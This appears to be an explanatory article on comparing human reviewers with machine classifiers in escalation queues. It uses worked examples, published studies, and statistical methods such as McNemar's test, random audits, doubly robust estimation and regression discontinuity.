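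Like open surgery, human reviewers get the difficult cases, but a review dashboard contains less information than the kidney-stone table. Surgeons used both open and keyhole surgery on small and large stones, so an analyst could compare the treatments within each group. On the dashboard, the machine has decided all the easy cases and people have decided all the hard ones, so separating the cases by difficulty does not allow the same comparison.

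A review queue has one advantage over the hospital data. If a machine escalates every case below a fixed confidence threshold, the organisation knows exactly why each case went to a person. *Confounding* points out that in the hospital data, an unrecorded factor, such as whether an experienced surgeon was available, could have affected both the choice of operation and its success.

Reviewers can improve the result even if they are better than the machine only on the cases they decide, whereas open surgery seemed to be better at everything. Suppose the machine's shadow accuracy is 60% and people would get 95% of the 9,000 machine-decided cases right. Over all 10,000 cases, people alone would be 93% accurate and the machine alone 94.2%. Together they are 95.7% accurate, because each decides the cases it is better at.

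### Both averages can fall while the system improves

Comparing this year's dashboard with last year's can be just as misleading as comparing people with the machine. Suppose the only change is that engineers improve the model, and it takes over the easier 500 of the 1,000 cases that used to go to people. People got 85% of those 500 right, and the new model gets 90%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
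| Machine's accuracy on its own cases | 98% (8,820 of 9,000) | 97.6% (9,270 of 9,500) |
| Reviewers' accuracy on the queue | 75% (750 of 1,000) | 65% (325 of 500) |
| System accuracy | 95.7% | 95.95% |

Both accuracy figures on the dashboard have fallen, the reviewers' by ten points, but the system makes 25 fewer mistakes. The reviewers get 325 of their remaining 500 cases right, just as they did before. The machine's accuracy has dropped because its new cases are harder than its old ones.

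This is a version of an effect that Feinstein, Sosin and Wells named in *The Will Rogers Phenomenon* (1985). They compared lung cancer patients first treated in 1977 with patients treated at the same institutions between 1953 and 1964. The later patients had higher six-month survival rates in each of the three main stages of the disease. But new scans had revealed cancer that had spread without causing symptoms, so doctors put many patients in a "bad" stage who would once have been in a "good" one. These patients had worse prospects than the others in the good stage and better prospects than the others in the bad stage, so moving them raised the survival rate of both stages without changing any patient's outcome. When Feinstein and colleagues grouped patients by symptoms, which the new scans could not alter, the two cohorts had similar survival rates.

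The name comes from the humorist Will Rogers, who joked that people who left Oklahoma for California raised the average intelligence of both states (quoted in *The Will Rogers phenomenon, breast cancer and race*).

In the review example, cases move from the group with the lower average to the group with the higher one, so both averages fall instead of rising. This happens whenever people were more than 75% accurate on the transferred cases and the machine is less than 98% accurate on them. The system as a whole improves only if the machine does better than people on those 500 cases. If the new model got only 80% of them right, the machine's figure would fall to 97.1% and the reviewers' to 65%, much as before, but system accuracy would drop to 95.45%.

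The same effect can make a bad decision look good. If the organisation gave the 500 cases back to the reviewers, the machine's accuracy would rise from 97.6% to 98% and the reviewers' from 65% to 75%. Both teams could report an improvement, although the system would make 25 more mistakes.

One safeguard is to track accuracy over all incoming cases. *What Does Standard 5.8 Measure?*, a paper on lung cancer surgery, makes the equivalent point that moving patients between stages cannot change survival in the whole group. Other factors can change it, however. In Feinstein and colleagues' data, survival for the whole group was also higher in 1977, and they found that the later patients had a head start because of when their survival began to be counted. A review system's accuracy can likewise rise just because easier cases are arriving.

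### Information from less accurate people

People who are less accurate than the machine may still have information that the machine lacks, and the organisation could use both answers. The identity assumes instead that the person's answer replaces the machine's. Under that assumption, if the machine's shadow accuracy is 80% and people are 75% accurate, the organisation should stop sending these cases to people.

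Suppose every case needs a yes or a no, and a reviewer's mistakes on the 1,000 escalated cases are unrelated to the machine's. The reviewer and the machine are both right on 600 cases and both wrong on 50. Only the machine is right on 200, and only the reviewer is right on 150. Their answer is right 92% of the time when they agree, but the machine is right only 57% of the time when they disagree. The reviewer's answers therefore help identify 350 doubtful cases, even though following the machine on those cases would still be better than following the reviewer.

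The organisation could then send the 350 disagreements to a second reviewer. If that reviewer were also 75% accurate and made unrelated mistakes, about 862 of the 1,000 answers would be right, compared with 800 from the machine alone. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because the machine and the two reviewers would tend to find some of the same cases hard.

*To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme example. Each case belongs to one of four categories, and two yes-or-no facts together determine which. The machine sees one fact and the person sees the other, so each can only narrow the answer to two categories and guess between them. Each is right half the time. A rule that uses the machine's fact to choose whose answer to accept is also right only half the time. A model that receives both facts is always right. The example is artificial,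 but it shows that people can have something to contribute even when the gain from escalation is zero.

### Doctors and patients with identical scores

Researchers can test whether people have such information without first building a system that uses it. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) developed a test called ExpertTest in *Auditing for Human Expertise*. Let X be the data available to the machine, Y the true outcome and Ŷ the expert's prediction. The test starts from the hypothesis that Ŷ provides no further information about Y once X is known. If so, swapping the expert's predictions for two cases with identical data should be as likely to reduce the number of errors as to increase it.

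ExpertTest pairs cases whose data are identical or as similar as possible. It then makes many copies of the dataset, and in each copy it gives every pair a 50% chance of having the expert's two predictions swapped. The p-value is roughly the share of copies in which the expert would have made fewer errors than they actually did. A very low value means the expert's record would be hard to explain without some information that isn't in the data.

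Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. For the machine's predictions, they used the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk based on nine facts about a patient, such as pulse and blood pressure. They treated a doctor's decision to admit a patient as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home.

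By this standard, the doctors were right only 55% of the time. Admitting every patient with a score above 7 would have been right 79% of the time. However, accuracy gives both kinds of error equal weight, and the doctors clearly did not. They admitted 86% of patients and caught 99% of those who went on to have a bad outcome, while the score with a cut-off of 7 caught 73%. A cut-off of 1 is a fairer comparison because it caught 98%, and it was still right more often than the doctors, at 60%.

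Alur and colleagues then formed 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts. In most pairs, swapping the doctors' decisions didn't change the number of errors, often because the doctors had admitted both patients. Swapping changed the number in 44 pairs, adding errors in 42 and removing them in two. If the doctors had known nothing relevant beyond the nine facts, the split should have been close to even, and the chance of a split this lopsided in their favour would be less than one in a billion.

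The doctors may have learned something from talking to patients that the score leaves out. For example, the score does not include blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. A model with access to patients' medication records might have the same information, though. The test also shows only that the information exists, and here it changed the number of errors in fewer than 5% of pairs.

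A more serious problem is that admission may affect the outcome. A bleed that doctors treat in hospital counts as a bad outcome, but a similar bleed that stops on its own at home does not. This would make the doctors seem to have chosen the right patients to admit. Alur and colleagues argue that the problem is much smaller here because specialists, not the emergency doctors, usually decided on treatment, and because the data include patients who returned. The problem could still account for some of the 42 pairs.

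### X-rays that look the same to eight models

ExpertTest works poorly on images, because two X-rays are almost never identical. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore look for cases that a chosen group of models cannot tell apart. They call a set of cases S "α-indistinguishable" if, for every model f in the group,

|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α,

where α is a small number. Within such a set, none of the models' predictions has more than a weak relationship with the outcome. If a person's predictions do, the person is adding information that those models lack.

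The study applied its method to 500 chest X-rays, which eight leading models from a public competition and three radiologists checked for atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. The reference answer was the majority vote of five other radiologists. Over all 500 X-rays, the radiologists and the models performed about equally well. But all eight models classified 148 of the X-rays as showing atelectasis. Within this group, the models could not separate patients who had the condition from those who didn't, while the radiologists partly could.

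The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung and 42 did not, so we can calculate ordinary accuracy.

| | Collapsed lungs found | Healthy lungs recognised | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight models | 100% | 0% | 71.6% |
| Radiologist 1 | 84.0% | 42.9% | 72.3% |
| Radiologist 2 | 72.6% | 47.6% | 65.5% |
| Radiologist 3 | 93.4% | 19.0% | 72.3% |

If an organisation had escalated these 148 cases, the first and third radiologists would each have got one more right than the models, and the second would have got nine fewer right. The radiologists' answers contain useful information, but simply substituting them for the models' answers uses almost none of it.

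Combining the reviewer's answer with the machine's improves the forecast. Before anyone consults a radiologist, each patient in this group has a 72% chance of having a collapsed lung. If the first radiologist sees a collapse, the chance rises to 79%. If not, it falls to 49%. A doctor could use that difference to decide who needs another scan. Alur and colleagues prove that using a person's predictions this way reduces the average squared error (the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome) by at least 4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)² compared with any model in the group, apart from a small allowance for α. On these 148 cases, forecasting 72% for everyone gives an error of 0.203, and using the first radiologist's answers reduces it to 0.187.

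These results have limits. The reference answer also came from radiologists, so a habit that radiologists share and the models lack would count as useful information even if it led to wrong diagnoses. A ninth model might also have separated the 148 patients. Still, an organisation that treats agreement between models as a sign of confidence would close these 148 cases without review, although the models were wrong on 28% of them.

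In a second experiment, people looked at photographs of groups who had tried an escape room and guessed whether each group had escaped. The most accurate set of participants was right 67.3% of the time, compared with 72.2% for a model. But among photographs that the model scored similarly, people's guesses were still related to the true result. The model used 33 features, such as the number of people and their ages, while the participants saw the whole photograph. Some of their advantage might disappear if the model were given the whole photograph too.

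The choice of models therefore affects what a positive result means. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), which uses the same framework, explains that if the group contains only models that an organisation could realistically use, a person who beats it may be making better use of the same data. But if the group contains every prediction rule that a human mind could plausibly follow, a person who beats it must have information that is missing from the data.

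### When people add nothing

Even experts' answers are not always informative. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) examined predictions about A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a web page to different visitors to see which works better. Experts were right 48.5% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed, and were no more accurate when they felt confident. A majority vote of 15 experts did no better, getting 24 of 50 tests right, because the experts tended to make the same mistakes. Statistically, their 15 opinions were worth fewer than two independent ones. Language models' predictions reflected many of the same assumptions about what makes a good page, so agreement between experts and models was weak evidence that either was right.

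Combining human and machine answers works only if the two make different mistakes and there is a way to exploit the difference, as *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) notes. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found both in a task that involved checking facts in AI-written text. Using the AI's confidence to combine its ratings with people's gave better results than either alone.

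The way an organisation presents cases can also eliminate the difference. In the same study, people relied too heavily on an AI assistant when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, and judged its help more sensibly when they saw only the search results and evidence it had found. If the reviewers in the 10,000-case example copied the machine's answer on every escalated case, their accuracy would fall from 75% to the machine's 60%, and they would no longer add 1.5 points to the system's accuracy.

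## How are people and machines compared on the same escalated cases?

A same-case comparison measures human and machine accuracy on identical cases. For each escalated case, the organisation separately collects the reviewer's own answer and the machine's shadow decision, and an auditor scores both against one reference answer. The result can mislead if the organisation collects the answers carelessly.

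### Collecting two separate answers

When the software escalates a case, it should save the shadow decision, the score and the model version. If engineers instead rerun the cases months later, they may be testing a newer model, possibly one trained on the reviewers' answers to those same cases.

A shadow decision also needs a cut-off. A machine with thresholds at 0.1 and 0.9 makes no decision on a post that scores 0.55, so someone has to choose a single score above which it would have removed the post. The natural choice is the cut-off the organisation would use if it had no reviewers. In the camera-trap experiment, for example, Bondi and colleagues used the cut-off at which the models were most accurate on their own. An analyst who tried many cut-offs on the queue and kept the best would overstate the machine's accuracy.

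Reviewers shouldn't see the shadow decision before they answer. Bondi and colleagues compared how often participants agreed with the models when the prediction was hidden and when it was visible. Seeing the prediction raised agreement by about 8 percentage points on average. The increase was 11.6 points when participants were unsure of their answer and 4.5 when they were confident. Seeing the prediction also made participants 5.1 points more accurate on pictures that the models had classified correctly and 8.7 points less accurate on those they had misclassified. Because the predictions influenced participants' answers, comparing those answers with the models' would not show what people can do by themselves.

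Some organisations normally show reviewers the machine's prediction. The gain from escalation is still worth measuring there, but the result applies to reviewers who see the prediction. To find out whether reviewers would do better without it, the organisation could hide it on a random half of the cases. Reviewers in a real queue usually know that a machine has passed them the case, so reviewers in a test should know this too. In the camera-trap experiment, this knowledge alone improved reviewers' results by 3.5 points.

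If the aim is to compare the judgement of the reviewer and the machine, both should have the same information. Suppose a reviewer can open a user's earlier posts, while the classifier reads only the latest one. If the reviewer scores 15 points higher, the whole gap might come from the earlier posts, and engineers might be able to close it by giving those posts to the classifier. If the aim is only to decide who should handle the cases today, each can use the information it normally has, but the organisation should record how that information differs.

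Differences in answer options can also bias the comparison. If reviewers can answer "unsure" but the machine must answer yes or no, an analyst may be tempted to leave out the unsure cases. That would raise the reviewers' measured accuracy by removing the cases they find hardest, just as a confidence threshold raises the machine's.

Finally, the auditor shouldn't know which answer came from whom. In many quality checks, the auditor starts from the reviewer's decision and judges whether it was right. An auditor who tends to agree with a colleague on close cases will make the reviewers look more accurate than they are.

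### A table for 1,000 cases

Suppose that reviewers have decided 1,000 escalated cases, and that the organisation has the machine's shadow decisions and a reference answer for each.

| | Machine right | Machine wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 450 | 300 | 750 |
| Person wrong | 150 | 100 | 250 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The reviewers were right on 75% of the cases and the machine on 60%, so the gain from escalation is 15 points. The 450 cases that both got right count equally towards the two scores, and the 100 that both got wrong count towards neither. Only the other 450 affect the difference. If b is the number of cases that only the person got right, c the number that only the machine got right, and n the total,

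gain = (b − c) / n = (300 − 150) / 1,000 = 15 points.

When the only possible answers are yes and no, exactly one of the reviewer and the machine is right whenever they disagree, so only disagreements affect the difference in their accuracy. An auditor can therefore measure the reviewers' gain over the machine by checking the 450 disagreements and skipping the 550 agreements. The auditor still has to calculate that gain over all 1,000 cases, because among the disagreements alone the reviewers were right 67% of the time and the machine 33%, which makes the gap look more than twice as large. Checking only the disagreements also leaves both accuracy figures unknown, because the auditor can't tell how many of the 550 shared answers were wrong.

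A different 1,000 cases would have produced a slightly different gain. To estimate how different, give each case a value of 1 if only the person was right, −1 if only the machine was right, and 0 otherwise. The average value is the gain, 0.15. The variance of the values is the average of their squares minus the square of their average:

(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)² = 0.45 − 0.0225 = 0.4275.

The standard error, which measures how much the average would typically vary from sample to sample, is √(0.4275/1,000), or about 0.0207. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of 0.15, from about 11 to 19 points.

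McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, asks whether the gain could be due to chance. If people and the machine were equally accurate on such cases, each of the 450 cases on which only one was right would be equally likely to favour either side, like a coin toss. The expected split would be 225 to 225. The test statistic measures how far the real split is from that:

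(b − c)² / (b + c) = 150² / 450 = 50.

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, and a value of 50 or more would occur less than once in a hundred billion times.

The test doesn't measure the size of the gain. If the queue had contained 10,000 cases, and the person and machine had been both right or both wrong on 9,550 of them, the statistic would still be 50, but the gain would be only 1.5 points. With 100 cases in the same proportions as the table, the statistic would be 5, which still passes the usual threshold, but the interval for the gain would run from about 2 to 28 points. An organisation could be fairly sure that people helped without knowing whether they helped enough to justify their cost.

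Testing people and machines on the same cases also tends to give a more precise answer than using two separate samples from the queue. It makes no difference in this table because the mistakes are unrelated (the share that both got right, 45%, is 75% of 60%). If the mistakes overlapped more at the same accuracy, with only the person right on 170 cases and only the machine right on 20, the interval would shrink to about 12.5 to 17.5 points. People and machines usually find some of the same cases hard, so real comparisons should be more precise when both are tested on the same cases.

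These calculations treat the cases as independent. If 200 of the 1,000 were copies of one viral image, or if two reviewers had decided most of them, the interval would be too narrow.

### The gain as a causal effect

Palomba and colleagues define the gain in the language of cause and effect. Let h(X) be the person's answer to a case with data X, f(X) the machine's answer and Y the reference answer. For each escalated case i, the effect of asking a person is

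τᵢ = 1{h(Xᵢ) = Yᵢ} − 1{f(Xᵢ) = Yᵢ},

where 1{...} equals 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 if it is false. This is the same value of 1, 0 or −1 as before. Its average over the escalated cases is the "average treatment effect on the deferred", or the gain from escalation.

This definition shows how unusual the situation is. In a drug trial, each patient either takes the drug or doesn't, so researchers never observe both outcomes for the same person. A review queue with shadow decisions provides both outcomes for every escalated case, and Palomba and colleagues call it an "almost perfect" design for causal inference. The machine's answers to the escalated cases may be missing, for instance because running the model is expensive or because its owner doesn't want to share them with an outside auditor. Palomba and colleagues then use regression discontinuity, which compares cases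 just either side of the escalation threshold.

An organisation that has only totals can still calculate how much reviewers improve on the machine's accuracy on escalated cases. It subtracts the accuracy of the machine alone from that of the whole system on the same cases, then divides the difference by the share escalated. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, an improvement of 1.5 points divided by 0.1 gives the gain of 15 points. This method doesn't need the individual shadow decisions, but it doesn't provide the counts b and c needed for McNemar's test.

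Palomba and colleagues tested their method on four real datasets. CIFAR-10H contains 10,000 photographs in ten categories, and the hate-speech dataset contains 25,000 posts in three categories. The other two have yes-or-no labels for whether 4,400 chest X-rays show a cloudy area in the lungs and whether 10,000 galaxies look smooth. They trained each system on 70% of the data, set the escalation threshold on another 10% and measured the gain on the remaining 20%. Measuring the gain on the same data used to set the threshold could exaggerate it, because the threshold may happen to suit those particular cases.

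The table gives approximate numbers of escalated cases. Its confidence intervals follow from the published gains and p-values.

| Dataset | Share the machine decided | Escalated test cases | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10H) | 90% | 200 | 26.5 points | 18 to 35 |
| Hate speech | 90% | 500 | 29.5 points | 24 to 35 |
| Chest X-rays | 80% | 175 | 20.9 points | 14 to 28 |
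| Galaxies | 90% | 200 | 9.6 points | 1 to 19 |
| Galaxies | 80% | 400 | 6.8 points | 0 to 14 |

People clearly helped on the first three datasets. System accuracy also rose on the galaxy dataset, but neither gain passed the strict threshold that Palomba and colleagues had set to allow for their many tests. They conclude that escalation would not improve on full automation for galaxies.

This claim is too strong, because failing a strict test on 200 galaxies is weak evidence that people add nothing. If the true gain were 9.6 points, the test would need about 700 escalated galaxies, three and a half times as many, for an average result to reach the threshold.

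In the galaxy data, the reference answer was the majority vote of 30 annotators, and the human answer came from one of those 30. Each person's vote therefore counted slightly towards the answer it was scored against, which makes the case for people a little weaker.

### Does the comparison favour people?

For both the photographs and the hate-speech posts, people's lead over the model was more than ten times larger on the escalated cases than on all cases. Both comparisons used the same people and model, so most of the lead on the escalated cases came from the choice of cases.

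Comparing people and machines only on the cases the machine escalated would be unfair to the machine if the aim were to find out who is better at the job overall. On galaxies, the model was more accurate than people over the whole dataset, even though people may have been better on the part it escalated. The selection would favour the machine if people instead kept the cases they were confident about and passed on the rest.

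But a manager deciding who should handle the escalated cases should count the machine's weakness on them, because that weakness is the reason for asking people. Adding easy cases would make the machine look better and the comparison less useful for this decision.

With both answers recorded, the organisation can also ask which cases people should keep reviewing. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 cases have scores close to the cut-off, and the machine is right on 52% of them and reviewers on 76%. On the other 400, the machine is right 72% of the time and reviewers 73.5%. People make 144 more correct decisions than the machine in the first group, but only six more in the second. The organisation could let the machine decide those 400 cases and lose little accuracy. It should check this on new cases first, because anyone who divides a queue in enough ways will find a group in which people seem to add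 nothing.

The comparison becomes unfair if cases are selected because the machine is known to have got them wrong. A confidence threshold uses only the machine's score, so the machine would have got some of the escalated cases right. If the scores are calibrated, its best guess on a set of yes-or-no cases should be right at least half the time, but this minimum doesn't apply to a set of known mistakes. An organisation could create such a set by accident if its software saved the machine's answer only when a reviewer overturned it. The machine would then look very inaccurate, and nobody could count the cases on which it was right and the reviewer wrong.

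### Reweighting the camera-trap pictures

Bondi and colleagues' experiment shows how much the selection of test cases can matter even within one queue. Participants who didn't see the models' predictions were right on 60.2% of the 80 escalated pictures in the test, compared with 50% for the models. The researchers had chosen those pictures so that the models would be right on exactly half. On all 1,297 escalated pictures, the models were right on 57.7%. The selection suited the researchers' purpose, which was to compare four ways of presenting a case, but it makes the models look worse than they were, so the ten-point gap is a weaker reason to ask people than it seems.

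People would probably have done better on the full set too, because they were right on 66.3% of the pictures that the models had classified correctly and 50.5% of the others. Giving the two groups their true weights produces an estimate of

0.577 × 66.3% + 0.423 × 50.5% = 59.6%.

The next table shows the same calculation for every 1,000 pictures, rounded so that the totals agree.

| | Balanced sample | True mix of escalated pictures |
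|---|---|---|
| Both right | 332 | 382 |
| Only the person right | 252 | 214 |
| Only the models right | 168 | 195 |
| Neither right | 248 | 209 |
| People's accuracy | 58.4% | 59.6% |
| Models' accuracy | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Gain from escalation | 8.4 points | 1.9 points |

Most of the advantage disappears, and the remaining gain of 1.9 points is probably too small to distinguish from zero with only 80 test pictures. If the gain is real, people would get about 25 more of the 1,297 pictures right than the models would. Reviewing all 1,297 would take people between two and four hours, at Bondi and colleagues' estimate of 5 to 10 seconds for a difficult picture.

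The calculation is approximate because the published figures are slightly inconsistent. The subgroup accuracies of 66.3% and 50.5% are reported as covering both conditions in which the prediction was hidden. They average 58.4% in a balanced sample, but accuracy across those two conditions was 60.2%. Accuracy was also 58.4% in the condition where participants had no information about the models, so the subgroup figures may describe only that condition.

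The size of the correction depends little on which figure is right. Moving to the true mix raises the models' accuracy by 7.7 points and people's by about 1.2, which reduces the gain by about 6.5 points. The ten-point gain would fall to just under four points. For participants who knew only that the AI had deferred, the gain would fall from 11.9 points to 5.4, which might be worth having. These estimates assume that the 40 pictures in each group were typical of the escalated pictures that the models got right or wrong.

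### Test sets built from a model's mistakes

Researchers who write tests for language models often use a model to remove questions that are too easy. Their results show how a model performs when its own weaknesses determine the test. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studies a filtering method called AFLite. An "adversary" model converts each question into a list of numbers. AFLite then trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the data, removes the questions that most of them answer correctly, and repeats the process until few easy questions are left.

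Phang and colleagues filtered four datasets with each of 18 adversary models and tested all 18 on the questions that remained. In one dataset, the task is to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Most models were right 80% to 90% of the time on the full dataset. After filtering with one of the strongest adversaries, no model was right more than 45% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing.

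When researchers tested a model on questions filtered with the same underlying model, it nearly always fell several places in the ranking of 18 and never rose. The rankings also changed a great deal depending on which model did the filtering, partly because the strongest filters squeezed all the scores into a narrow range.

A review queue could cause the same problem when an organisation wants to replace its model. If engineers compare the old and new models on cases that the old one escalated, the new one will have an advantage even if the two are equally good overall, because the sample was selected for being hard for the old model. The new model may be confident and correct on many of those cases but do poorly on others that the old model handled easily. A fair test needs a random sample of all incoming cases.

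People have the same advantage as the new model. If they beat the machine by 15 points on the cases it escalated, a different model of similar overall accuracy might also beat it by several points. Running a second model on those cases would show how much of the gain requires a person, and would usually cost much less than more human review.

AFLite also tended to keep questions on which human annotators disagreed. Five people had labelled each question in two of the datasets, and they agreed less on the questions that remained after stronger filtering. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They recommend evaluating a wide range of models on such datasets and not using the adversary to measure the questions' difficulty.

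Some tests select more directly for questions that models fail. In ANLI, another dataset that Phang and colleagues examined, people wrote questions to fool a particular model. RoBERTa-Large, the target in the second and third rounds, scored well below chance on them. Reviewers for *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a test of very difficult questions, were told to discard any exact-match question that a model got right. This rule means the models that screened those questions start with a score near zero, so their scores can't be used to estimate how much better people are.

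Excluding questions that models get right does not determine how well people will do on the rest. *Humanity's Last Exam* rejects questions that are too easy, and many of its questions would defeat anyone without specialist knowledge. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) instead sought simple questions that models sometimes get wrong, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each original question had to be easy for people without special expertise and had to produce at least one error when five models attempted it four times each, in May and June 2026. This selection would favour people in a comparison with those five models on the test.

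However, the requirement for failure was quite weak. If each of the five models had a 97% chance of answering a question correctly on any one attempt, the chance of at least one mistake in 20 independent attempts would be about 46%. So it is unsurprising that the five best of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues went on to test were right 96% to 98% of the time on single attempts. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to answer all four versions of a question correctly on each of four attempts. A reviewer who handles thousands of similar cases may also slip occasionally, so a comparison that requires perfect consistency from the machine should require it from people too.

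*HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, selects its questions in two separate steps. Its designers first check that each question is clear, that it has a single answer that depends on the image, and that people can solve it. They then remove questions that are too easy for current models, a step they say does not affect whether a question is valid for people. When better models arrive, the designers can repeat the second step without changing the human standard.

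## How can they be compared when only one of them decided each case?

A same-case comparison needs an answer from both a person and the machine for every case, and many organisations have only one of the two. People never see the cases the machine closes, and some software discards the machine's answer when it escalates a case. In the example of 10,000 cases, people get 750 of the 1,000 escalated cases right, but nobody knows how they would do on the other 9,000. Their accuracy over all 10,000 could be anywhere from 7.5%, if they got all of those wrong, to 97.5%, if they got all of them right. If the organisation has also lost the machine's shadow decisions on the escalated cases, the machine's accuracy over all 10,000 could be anywhere from 88.2% to 98.2%.

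Narrowing these ranges requires either new data or assumptions. Collecting a random sample of the missing answers is the most reliable method because it needs the fewest assumptions.

### Random audits

In a random audit, the organisation draws machine-decided cases at random, with a known probability, and gives them to people. Suppose it draws 180 of the 9,000, or 2%, and people get 97% of them right. Each audited case then represents 50 machine-decided cases, while each escalated case represents only itself, because people saw all of those. The estimate of human accuracy on all cases is

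(0.97 × 180 × 50 + 750 × 1) / 10,000 = (8,730 + 750) / 10,000 = 94.8%.

This is inverse-probability weighting. If a person had probability πᵢ of seeing case i, the case counts 1/πᵢ times, which is 50 for an audited case and 1 for an escalated one. With N incoming cases, and cᵢ equal to 1 if the person was right and 0 if not,

estimated accuracy = (1/N) × Σ cᵢ/πᵢ,

where the sum covers only the cases people decided. A machine-decided case has a 2% chance of counting 50 times and a 98% chance of not counting at all, so over many possible audits it counts once on average. Leaving out the weights would give about 78%, because escalated cases make up 85% of the cases people decided but only 10% of all cases.

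The audit is far too small to show that people, at 94.8%, are more accurate than the machine alone, at 94.2%. The standard error of the figure for people is 0.9 × √(0.97 × 0.03/180), or about 1.1 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 92.6% to 97%. Each extra mistake in the audit lowers the estimate by half a point, so the 0.6-point gap amounts to roughly one mistake.

Auditing about 5,900 cases would reduce the standard error to about 0.2 points, and a gap of 0.6 points would then be hard to attribute to chance. An organisation could spread those audits over many days of incoming cases. If it cared only about these 10,000 cases, about 3,600 audits would be enough, because they would cover a large share of the 9,000 in question. Both audit counts treat the machine's 94.2% as exact.

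Finding out whether human reviewers or the machine is better overall takes much more work than finding out whether escalation helps, because only the overall comparison requires auditing cases the machine decided.

Random audits can still give misleading estimates. If staff choose cases because users complained about them, nobody knows each case's probability of selection, so the weights are guesses. If a rule exempts some cases, such as posts with scores above 0.99, weighting can't correct for the missing cases. Very small probabilities also make the estimate unstable. A case with a one-in-1,000 chance of being audited counts as 1,000 cases, so a single mistake on it would lower the estimate by ten points.

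Reviewers may also treat audited cases differently. If these cases arrive in a separate batch, reviewers may notice that nearly all of them are easy and start skimming. Mixing them into the normal queue without a label avoids this, but it measures how reviewers handle an easy case among many hard ones. Their accuracy might be higher or lower if they had to decide all 10,000 cases.

### When the machine's answers are missing

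The same reasoning applies when the missing answers are the machine's. In *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023) imagine an image-recognition service with a free version that declines some pictures and a paid version that always answers. A customer who has tried only the free version wants to know how good the paid one would be. Choe and colleagues call this the "counterfactual score", the average score the classifier would have had if it had not been allowed to abstain.

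They show that this score can be estimated from the answers the classifier did give if two conditions hold. The first is that, among cases with the same data, whether the classifier abstains is unrelated to whether its answer would have been right. This holds automatically if the test cases weren't used in training, because the classifier then has no access to their correct answers. The second, called positivity, is that every kind of case has some chance of getting an answer. A fixed confidence threshold violates positivity because the classifier never answers below it, so the classifier could be arbitrarily bad on those cases without anyone knowing.

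When both conditions hold, Choe and colleagues recommend a "doubly robust" estimate, which combines two models. One predicts the classifier's score s on a case with data x, and the other predicts its probability of abstaining. If μ(x) and π(x) are these predictions, and a is 1 if the classifier answered and 0 if it abstained, each case contributes

μ(x) + [a / (1 − π(x))] × (s − μ(x)).

The first term is a prediction of the score. The second corrects that prediction using the answered cases, each weighted by the inverse of its estimated probability of being answered. The remaining error depends on the product of the errors in two models, one for the score and one for that probability, so the estimate can be good even if each model is only roughly right.

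Choe and colleagues tested this on simulated data with two classifiers that tended to abstain near their own decision boundaries. On the cases they answered, the classifiers were right 86% and 81% of the time. Over all cases, the figures were 86% and 74%, so the gap on answered cases was less than half the real gap. They then drew 1,000 samples of 2,000 cases each and calculated 95% confidence intervals for the gap in three ways. The intervals should miss the true gap about 5% of the time.

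| Method | Intervals that missed (flexible models) | Average width | Intervals that missed (simple linear models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted scores only | 91% | 1 point | 100% |
| Inverse-probability weights only | 3% | 12 points | 76% |
| Doubly robust | 5% | 6 points | 100% |

With flexible models, the doubly robust intervals contained the true value as often as they should and were half as wide as those from weighting alone. Every method failed with simple linear models, which could not capture the pattern of abstentions. An organisation that sets the probabilities itself doesn't have to estimate them, which removes one of the two possible sources of error.

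Choe and colleagues also tested the method in a case where positivity failed. They compared two image classifiers that used the same underlying model but abstained below different fixed thresholds, so the true gap was zero. The method's 95% interval included zero. This result is weak evidence that fixed thresholds are harmless, because any error in estimating the model's hidden answers would affect both classifiers and could largely cancel out.

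Palomba and colleagues object that random abstention is impractical, and even unethical, in systems that pass cases to human experts. Their objection is reasonable if random abstention means letting a machine diagnose patients whose scans it can't classify confidently. It is much weaker against random audits, which add human review to cases the machine would have closed, or against shadow decisions, which nobody acts on.

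### Comparing cases on either side of the threshold

If nothing was randomised and the shadow decisions are gone, Palomba and colleagues fall back on regression discontinuity, which compares cases that only just qualify for human review with similar cases that only just don't. Suppose a machine escalates every case where its confidence is below 0.80. It is right on 79% of the cases between 0.80 and 0.81, and people are right on 85% of those between 0.79 and 0.80. The two sets of cases should be almost equally difficult, so most of the six-point difference probably comes from who decided them.

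In practice, analysts fit a line to the cases on each side and measure the gap between the two lines at the threshold. Let K be a score that rises as the argument for asking a person gets stronger, and let the machine escalate every case with K at or above κ. If T is 1 when the system's final answer is right and 0 when it is wrong,

gain at the threshold = lim(k↓κ) E[T | K = k] − lim(k↑κ) E[T | K = k].

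The first limit approaches the threshold from the side where humans decided the cases, and the second from the side where the machine did. The method also works in reverse, for example in a hospital that has started letting a model diagnose some patients and has no doctors' diagnoses for them.

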